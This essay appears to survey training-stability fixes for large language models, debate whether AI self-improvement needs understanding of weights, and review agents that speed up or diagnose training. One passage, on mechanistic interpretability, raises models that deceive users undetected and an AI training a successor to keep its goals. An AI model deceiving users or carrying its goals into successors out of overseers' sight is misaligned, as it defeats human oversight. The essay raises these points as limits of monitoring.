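Developers could have used lower learning rates, higher precision and more rollbacks instead of these fixes. K2-Horizon's largest model is good evidence that these alternatives can be enough. It had frequent spikes for most of its 15.1 trillion tokens of pre-training, but after further training on longer texts it scored 82.6 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. GLM-5.1, which has twice as many parameters, scored 84.4.

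Lower learning rates probably make spikes milder. The team counts a score above 5 as a spike. In the first phase of pre-training, half of the spikes in the largest model's final history peaked at about 17 or higher. In the last three stages of its later training, when the learning rate was a tenth as high, the model had ten spikes in 24,500 steps, and none scored above 5.8. The data and text lengths had also changed, so the learning rate may not explain the whole difference.

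But engineers can't lower the learning rate indefinitely. The K2-V2 team found that progress stalled when the rate fell below 1% of its peak, so it stopped the decay there. It also warns that small learning rates can interact badly with limited numerical precision, because smaller updates are more likely to be lost to rounding. Training at a lower rate may therefore require more precise arithmetic, which is slower. In the test runs for NVIDIA's Kumo Tabular models, FP32 took 37% longer than 16-bit formats.

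DeepSeek's experience is the best evidence against relying on rollbacks. Its engineers found them inadequate as a long-term solution because the spikes kept returning, although anticipatory routing still begins with a short rollback. DeepSeek doesn't report how many rollbacks it needed or how much compute it lost, so it's unclear whether rollbacks alone would have failed completely or only wasted too much compute.

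DeepSeek's larger model has 49 billion active parameters and trained on 33 trillion tokens, which takes about $9.7 \times 10^{24}$ operations by the same rule of thumb. If spikes had wasted another 8%, the wasted compute would have been more than a third of what it took to pre-train the largest K2-Horizon model.

Before any fine-tuning, the smaller DeepSeek-V4 model scored 68.3 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 65.5 for DeepSeek-V3.2, although it uses 13 billion active parameters instead of 37 billion. These scores don't show how much the fixes contributed, because DeepSeek also changed the attention design, the data and the optimizer, and nobody has trained the same model without the clamp and anticipatory routing.

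The fixes may matter most when they make a better design usable. For example, Muon seems to train models more efficiently than AdamW, but it tends to produce large attention logits, which QK-norm and QK-Clip control. If Muon would be too risky for a large run without such a fix, the fix accounts for some of Muon's advantage over AdamW. It can't account for more than that advantage, because developers could have used AdamW instead.

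Hyper-connections replace each token's single hidden state with several parallel ones, which a matrix mixes at every layer. DeepSeek found that training often became unstable when many such layers were stacked, which kept the design from scaling. Its models therefore use a constrained version, in which the entries of the mixing matrix can't be negative and each row and column must add up to one. With these constraints, mixing can't make the values grow from layer to layer. For example, if two parallel states have values of 10 and 2, and each keeps 70% of its own value and takes 30% of the other's, the results are 7.6 and 4.4, and the total is still 12.

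The Motif team adopted the constrained version of hyper-connections, but large activation outliers still built up over the layers. The team traced them to another part of the design, which could multiply each half-layer's output by up to 2 before adding it to the parallel states. Gradually lowering this limit to 1 during training reduced the buildup without clipping any activations. The value of both repairs depends on how much better hyper-connections are than the obvious alternative, an ordinary transformer layer.

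## Whether reading these statistics counts as understanding the weights

The engineers who developed these fixes measured their networks closely but could rarely say what any of the weights did. This is relevant to an old argument that a self-improving AI can't become much more intelligent unless someone, perhaps the AI itself, understands how its intelligence works.

### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves made an early version of the argument in their 2011 article "The Singularity Isn't Near," a reply to Ray Kurzweil, who had predicted superhuman AI by 2045. *Existential risk from AI*, an online collection of arguments, reproduces the key passages. Allen and Greaves claimed that nobody could write the necessary software without a deep scientific understanding of cognition, and that such understanding gets harder to extend as it grows,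 because each new level of detail takes more specialized knowledge and more complicated theories. They called this growing difficulty the complexity brake.

According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, the software could come from understanding the brain in detail, copying a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch, but the article describes all three as unlikely by 2045. A good brain scan wouldn't be enough without knowledge of how the brain's parts behave, and the complexity brake would slow AI research as well as neuroscience. AI Impacts objects that the article doesn't measure how fast understanding grows or how much is necessary, so it can't support a particular date.

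Allen and Greaves wrote about people's understanding of the mind, not a neural network's understanding of its own weights. The idea that a machine would have to understand itself is older. *Lossy self-improvement*, a post by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert in the newsletter Interconnects, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 description of a "seed AI", a system designed to understand, modify and repeatedly improve itself. Yudkowsky expected the full benefits only once the system substantially understood its own workings.

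It is easy to imagine understanding a program by reading its code, but weights are not readable in that way. New Savanna's *Recursive self-improvement is an incoherent idea* (2026) makes this objection in a published conversation with Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude replied that a model examining its own weights would find hundreds of billions of numbers with no readable meaning at the level of concepts or intentions.

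The same reply also makes a weak argument from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, concluding that no system can fully analyse itself. Gödel proved that a consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic contains true statements it can't prove. But an AI doesn't have to prove every truth about itself to find a better learning rate, and it can experiment on a copy or a smaller model.

These ideas are more persuasive in combination:

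1. A model's abilities are in its weights.
2. A developer, human or AI, who doesn't know how the weights produce an ability can't work out which change would improve it, and has to try changes and measure the results.
3. Trials are cheap in small models, but some problems appear only in large ones, where every trial is expensive.
4. The easy improvements run out first, so each further improvement takes more trials.
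5. Self-improvement therefore slows down unless the AI comes to understand its weights, and the complexity brake slows that too.

The argument depends heavily on the claim that developers who don't understand the weights can only use trial and error. Summary statistics offer something between the two. An engineer who sees one head's largest attention logit pass 1,000 doesn't know what the head is for, but no longer has to search the whole network for the problem.

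### How much past progress depended on understanding

The obvious reply is that AI has already improved greatly without anyone understanding the weights. In 2011, Cannon argued in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* that scanning technology lets people model and simulate systems they don't understand. Allen and Greaves had partly anticipated this argument with their point about scans, but neural networks are a better example. Developers write the architecture, the loss function and the optimizer, and training finds the weights. Language models now write software and solve difficult mathematical problems, although nobody has the deep science of cognition that Allen and Greaves thought necessary.

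Current forms of self-improvement don't require anyone to interpret the weights either. The survey *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* (2026) lists several already in use. Models revise their own answers, train on data they generated, rewrite the software that turns them into agents, and discover algorithms that improve the infrastructure for AI development.

The stability fixes also support the reply. Engineers used z-loss for years before anyone tested an explanation of why it worked, and DeepSeek finished training its V4 models with two techniques it couldn't fully explain.

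But the reply is weaker as a forecast, because earlier gains also took a lot of human work and rapidly growing amounts of compute, and the easiest discoveries may already have been made. Lambert accepts that models will become central to AI development but still expects the complexity brake to make progress closer to linear than exponential. The engineers knew how a softmax saturates, how Adam divides its updates and how BF16 rounds, but they mostly didn't know what the trained weights had come to represent.

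### Four tests of understanding

Whether reading these statistics counts as understanding the weights depends on what that understanding should let people do. The simplest test is whether they can predict a failure before it happens, ideally in a model that nobody has trained yet.

Control is a stricter test. The philosopher James Woodward argued in *Making Things Happen* (2003) that one thing causes another if intervening on the first would change the second. The intervention must not affect the outcome by some other route. Suppose that runs with high learning rates have larger attention logits and also fail more often. The logits may be harmless, because the learning rate could cause both. To find out, an experimenter has to set the largest logit $L$ directly and leave the learning rate alone. The question is whether

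$$P(\text{failure} \mid \mathrm{do}(L = \ell))$$

changes with $\ell$, where "do" means that the experimenter sets the value instead of merely observing it.

A third ability is explanation. In *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017), Henk de Regt proposed that scientists find a theory intelligible when they can recognize its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. Someone who knows that gas pressure comes from molecules hitting the walls can see that heating a sealed container raises the pressure. Similarly, someone who knows that BF16 values lie farther apart at larger magnitudes can see why a shift shared by all the output logits is harmful, and why a more precise LM head should help even if the logits keep growing.

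Chen and colleagues found that z-loss, centering the output embeddings and training the LM head with gradient descent all keep the rounding error small, although they intervene in different places. They suggest that this shared effect is why all three methods work.

Representation is the most demanding of the four tests, and it comes more from mechanistic interpretability than from philosophy. To pass it, a researcher must explain what the weights represent or compute, as in the account of how two attention heads together continue a repeated phrase. The table shows the results of all four tests for the five fixes.

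| Fix | Prediction | Control | Explanation | Representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss-spike diagnosis | Barely: the gradient norm rises only about ten steps ahead | Partly: lowering $\beta_2$ reduced spikes in small models | Partly: Adam's shrinking second moment explains some spikes | No: gradients and loss don't show what a layer has learned |
| QK-norm and QK-Clip | Yes: small models forecast the divergence of a 4.8-billion-parameter one | Yes: forcing the logits to be very large damaged learning | Partly: researchers disagree about why logits grow | No: the largest logit doesn't show which words it linked |
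| z-loss | Partly: rounding error grew sharply before each failure | Yes: a 32-bit LM head prevented the failures | Mostly: rounding error explains much of the harm | No: a shift shared by all tokens doesn't affect the prediction |
| Outlier-aware quantization | Partly: outliers follow perplexity, but training choices matter too | Yes: keeping a few dimensions in 16 bits restored accuracy | Partly: Adam and normalization gains probably help create outliers | Hardly: zeroing outliers ruins a model but doesn't reveal their meaning |
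| Handling of attention sinks | Partly: heads that can't otherwise switch off usually form sinks | Yes: gates on the heads' outputs nearly eliminated sinks | Mostly: softmax makes an idle head attend to something | Partly: sinks switch heads off, and massive activations act as constants |

Engineers did best on control, which is unsurprising because they wouldn't have adopted a fix that gave none. But a fix can work without identifying a cause in Woodward's sense. QK-norm limits the attention logits and also changes the gradients, so a successful run with it doesn't prove that large logits caused the instability. The experiment that set the largest logit to chosen values is better evidence.

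Attention sinks are the main exception in the last column, because researchers worked out what a head is doing when it attends to the first token. Output gates, which remove the sinks, improved model quality more clearly than fixes aimed only at stability, so deeper understanding may lead to better models. But this is only one case, and removing the sinks accounted for only part of the improvement.

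### Is this alchemy?

A sceptic could describe most of this work as trial and error with better measurements. In December 2017, Ali Rahimi said in a talk written with Benjamin Recht that machine learning had become alchemy. The two had just won a prize at the field's largest conference for a ten-year-old paper. Rahimi acknowledged that alchemy had produced useful metals, glass and medicines. But its practitioners also held false theories, and he feared that machine learning was adopting methods in the same way. His main example was batch normalization, a popular technique whose standard explanation nobody had properly tested. He asked for simple experiments to show why methods work.

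A follow-up by Rahimi and Recht described an engineer whose model stopped working after another team changed the software's default rounding method. Rounding later turned out to cause several of the failures in large language models.

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, called the comparison insulting and wrong. He replied that engineers have often built things before they could explain them, such as the steam engine before thermodynamics. He also warned that researchers had once neglected neural networks for more than a decade because they lacked a theory for them, even though the networks worked.

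A good example of the method Rahimi disliked comes from chemistry. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) describes MIST, a family of models whose training loss sometimes spiked and didn't recover. The team analysed the weight matrices, then varied the architecture and training settings to test several possible causes. Some changes made no difference. Smaller batches made the spikes come earlier, and a much lower learning rate prevented them but slowed training and gave a worse final loss. The fix was to normalize before each half-layer and lower Adam's $\beta_2$.

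The MIST team used trial and error, but it also compared hypotheses, and its ablations showed that these two changes were the important ones. Later work on Adam's second moment gives a plausible reason why lowering $\beta_2$ helped.

Most of these fixes came before a good explanation, as LeCun's account of the order of events would suggest, but Rahimi and Recht were right that the explanations were worth having. Without one, developers had little basis for choosing a z-loss coefficient, and many copied PaLM's. Later experiments explained logit growth and rounding error by using small models and changing one thing at a time, which is close to what Rahimi and Recht had asked for.

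### Understanding training without understanding the model

A more favourable view is that being able to predict and control training is a way of understanding it, though not of understanding the trained model. Physicists can explain an engine with temperature and pressure without following any single molecule. Similarly, researchers can use the largest attention logit or the second moment to describe the state of a training run without knowing what the model has learned.

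Some of these statistics give early warning when researchers choose them with a particular mechanism in mind. *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* (2026) deliberately introduced faults into training and tracked several parts of the network separately. In one run, the spectrum of the weight updates, which shows how strongly they act in different directions, departed from its normal pattern about 4,000 steps before the loss began to rise. Loss and gradient norm were still falling then. The attention and router monitors also responded differently, which helped locate the fault. In *K2-Horizon*, the gradient norm gave only ten steps of warning, but the 4,000-step figure comes from a single run with a planted fault.

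Developers can sometimes rule out a failure by proof. The constraints on the hyper-connections in *DeepSeek-V4* guarantee that the mixing matrix $B$ can't lengthen a vector, so for any input $x$

$$\lVert Bx\rVert \le \lVert x\rVert$$

The same holds for the product of two such matrices, so the guarantee extends to any number of layers. The proof covers only the mixing step, and other parts of a layer can still produce large values. But it easily passes de Regt's test and requires no knowledge of what any state represents.

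This kind of understanding may be more useful for self-improvement. An AI would need to know what its weights do if it edited them directly, but to train a successor it mainly needs to know which architecture, data and settings produce a better model, and whether the run will stay stable. The fact that weights are unreadable is therefore a strong argument against self-improvement by direct editing, but a much weaker one against self-improvement by training a successor, which is also how people improve AI today.

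### What a mechanistic account would add

Mechanistic interpretability researchers could reply that these statistics leave out the important part. QK-Clip would treat two heads with the same largest attention logit identically, even if one links a pronoun to a name and the other attends mostly to the first token. Two models could have the same loss and equally healthy statistics but differ in whether they deceive their users. If an AI trained a successor that was supposed to keep its goals, none of these numbers would show whether the successor had kept them.

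This is a limitation, but interpretability researchers disagree about how much their methods can deliver. In March 2025, a team at Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features that people can try to label, did worse than simple linear classifiers at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. The team gave the method lower priority. A month later, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei argued that progress in interpretability was urgent, because people should be able to examine AI systems reliably before those systems become extremely powerful. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety replied in May that years of work had produced little of practical use, and that large models may be too complex for a compact explanation.

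In December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed judging interpretability by its progress on measurable tasks instead of aiming for a complete account of a network. Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the more ambitious goal. In light of this debate, the representation test looks less separate from the others, because a claim about representation also has to pass the control test. A label such as "this feature represents sarcasm" is only a guess until someone changes the feature and the model's behaviour changes as the label implies.

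None of the five fixes began with a full account of what some part of a model computes, though the work on idle attention heads came closest. This is decent evidence that developers can keep training stable without such an account, but it doesn't show that they can predict what a model will do after training without one.

### Agents that make training faster

If summary statistics are enough to repair training, AI agents might be able to do the repairs. Most of the evidence on agents comes from making a working training program faster, where the agent changes something, runs the program and gets a score. Diagnosing a failing run is a different task because the agent has to start from a symptom and find the cause.

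Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, tested agents on a public competition to train a small GPT-2 model as quickly as possible. By May 2025, people had cut the time from 45 minutes to less than 3. The benchmark contains 19 of these improvements. For each, the agent gets the previous record's program and tries to match the next record, with or without hints. If the previous record took $t_{\text{old}}$, the next human record $t_{\text{new}}$ and the agent's program $t_{\text{agent}}$, the score is

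$$\frac{t_{\text{old}} - t_{\text{agent}}}{t_{\text{old}} - t_{\text{new}}}$$

If people cut a ten-minute run to eight minutes and the agent cuts it to nine, the agent has recovered half of the speed-up.

Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% of a speed-up on average. OpenAI's o3-mini got the best result, 46%, when given pseudocode, a text description and a short paper explaining the improvement. DeepSeek-R1 usually did worse with a single hint than with none, apparently because it attempted complicated changes and introduced bugs. When o3-mini had to build on its own earlier programs, it recovered about 60% of the first speed-up, 20% of the second and none of the third.

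These were early-2025 models, and agents have improved a lot since then. In March 2026, Fortune reported on autoresearch, a system by Andrej Karpathy. Over two days, the agent ran 700 experiments on a small language model and found 20 changes that made training faster. Together, these changes cut the training time of a somewhat larger model by 11%.

One of these changes concerned QK-norm. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), a blog post based on Karpathy's account, the agent noticed that the normalized attention was too diffuse because it had no scale multiplier. The original QK-norm included one. An agent could find this fix by adding a multiplier and checking the loss, without knowing what any head attends to. Karpathy described the changes as real improvements but not groundbreaking research.

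Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) gives more detail on what such agents can't yet do. The company let two agents, based on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, work on a version of the competition that fixes the model and data and counts training steps. They made about 10,000 runs and used about 14,000 GPU-hours. Their best result was 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990.

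The agents were good at tuning settings and combining known methods, but when the company required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline. They also relied on methods that people published during the experiment. They tended to keep adding components and rarely tested removing them, and the company judged that they understood poorly how the components interact. In the last round, removing harmful components and retuning some settings saved about 20 steps. People intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress. The company reported these results informally, from its own experiment, and describes them as a lower bound.

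The two experiments illustrate both sides of the argument about understanding. Karpathy's agent needed about 35 experiments per useful change. At Prime Intellect's average of 1.4 GPU-hours per run, each useful change would take about 49 GPU-hours. If each test required a full-length run of 300,000 GPU-hours, one useful change would take 10.5 million GPU-hours. Agents can therefore make progress by trial and error as long as results from small models carry over to large ones. Where they don't, an agent needs some way to reject most bad ideas before testing them.

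### Agents that diagnose training

Agents have also begun to monitor and correct training runs. In *Interactive Training* (2025), researchers deliberately set the learning rate far too high and gave OpenAI's o4-mini a summary of recent losses, learning rates and step counts. At every step, the model could double the learning rate, halve it or leave it unchanged. It lowered the rate, and training recovered. This shows that a language model can act on training logs, but the researchers had chosen the fault, picked out the relevant numbers and let the model change only one setting, and a much simpler program might have done just as well.

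*AI Training Manager* (2026) gives a language model more freedom to change the training recipe, within fixed limits. The model can intervene at regular intervals, after receiving selected measurements, the current settings, recent evaluations and a record of its earlier interventions. The system reduced the final validation loss of a small language model by 54.3% in a test meant to cause overfitting, where a model memorizes its training text instead of learning general patterns. However, overfitting is a different problem from a loss spike, and a stress test leaves more room for improvement than a well-tuned run.

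Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards for its answers, needs a wider range of measurements. *AutoRL* (2026) has four monitoring agents, which watch the optimization, the model's attempts at its tasks, the evaluations and the efficiency of the run. When they report a problem, other agents investigate it and recommend a change. A coordinating agent reviews the recommendation and applies it during the run or after going back to a checkpoint. A human researcher still specifies the data, the objectives, the budget and the tools the agents may use.

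The best example of diagnosis in a realistic setting is in *No Second Run*, where agents found and traced an expert imbalance that nobody had planted. The imbalance in individual layers rose well before the model's benchmark scores levelled off, so the agents had a signal that ordinary evaluation would have missed at that stage.

Judged by the four tests, the agents found an early sign of trouble and proposed a cause, but the evidence of control is limited because the team changed several settings at once. Although this is only one case, it tests diagnosis much better than a speed competition does, because the agents had to find the problem before anyone could fix it.

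### Who chooses the numbers?

Logged numbers suit agents well because they are short, frequent and easy to compare with a threshold, but someone still has to decide what to log, which is often the hard part. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a large MoE model whose team built a detailed monitoring system before training. Some experts had effectively stopped working even though the router's token distribution statistics looked healthy. In other cases, only a few experts had extreme activations. If one expert in 300 produced activations 100 times the normal size, the average over all experts would rise by only a third, so an agent that saw only the average could easily miss the problem. The team used these measurements to guide fixes, and the run had a single loss spike.

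People found the useful statistics mostly by thinking about the architecture and the arithmetic. Someone who knows that a softmax saturates and that BF16 is coarse at large values has an obvious reason to track the largest attention logit and the size of the output logits. Current language models are trained on textbooks and papers that contain this knowledge, so an AI doesn't need to understand its own weights to choose these statistics.

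An agent could also log thousands of statistics and look for those that change before a failure. Logging costs little, but chance matches become a problem. Suppose that any given statistic has a one-in-four chance of rising before a failure for unrelated reasons. The chance that it rises before all five of five failures is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^5 = \tfrac{1}{1024}$$

Kimi K2 has 3,904 attention heads. If the agent recorded one number for each head and those numbers varied independently, about four would appear to predict the failures perfectly by chance. Heads don't vary independently, so the actual count could be higher or lower. The agent would then have to intervene on each candidate, as Woodward's account requires, and see whether the failures change.

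The divergence caused by large attention logits appeared in small models at high learning rates, so an agent could have run such experiments with a tiny fraction of the compute a large run needs. But Meta's smaller models didn't show the explosive divergence that its largest one did. For failures like that, an agent would have very few examples to learn from and could test few interventions, because each would require a large run.

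Lambert expects agents to do well at improving a single number and much less well at balancing many at once, which he considers the main skill of the best researchers. He also points out that a lower loss doesn't reliably make a model more useful to people, so an agent that optimizes the loss may be pursuing the wrong target. Prime Intellect's agents fit his view because they kept adding components without checking how those components interacted. *No Second Run* is some evidence against it, because its agents had to connect measurements from individual layers with code and settings.

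Lambert's other main point is that adding agents eventually stops helping. He cites Amdahl's law, which limits how much a task can speed up when only part of it can run in parallel. If agents can take over a share $p$ of the work and $n$ of them divide it perfectly, the overall speed-up is

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/n}$$

With $p = 0.9$, a thousand agents make the work about 9.9 times as fast, and no number of agents can make it more than 10 times as fast. If humans still choose what to measure, decide what counts as a better model and allocate compute for large runs, those tasks could set this limit even if agents handle every alarm. Agents could raise the limit by taking over some of those decisions, and the 2026 diagnosis of the expert imbalance suggests they have started to.
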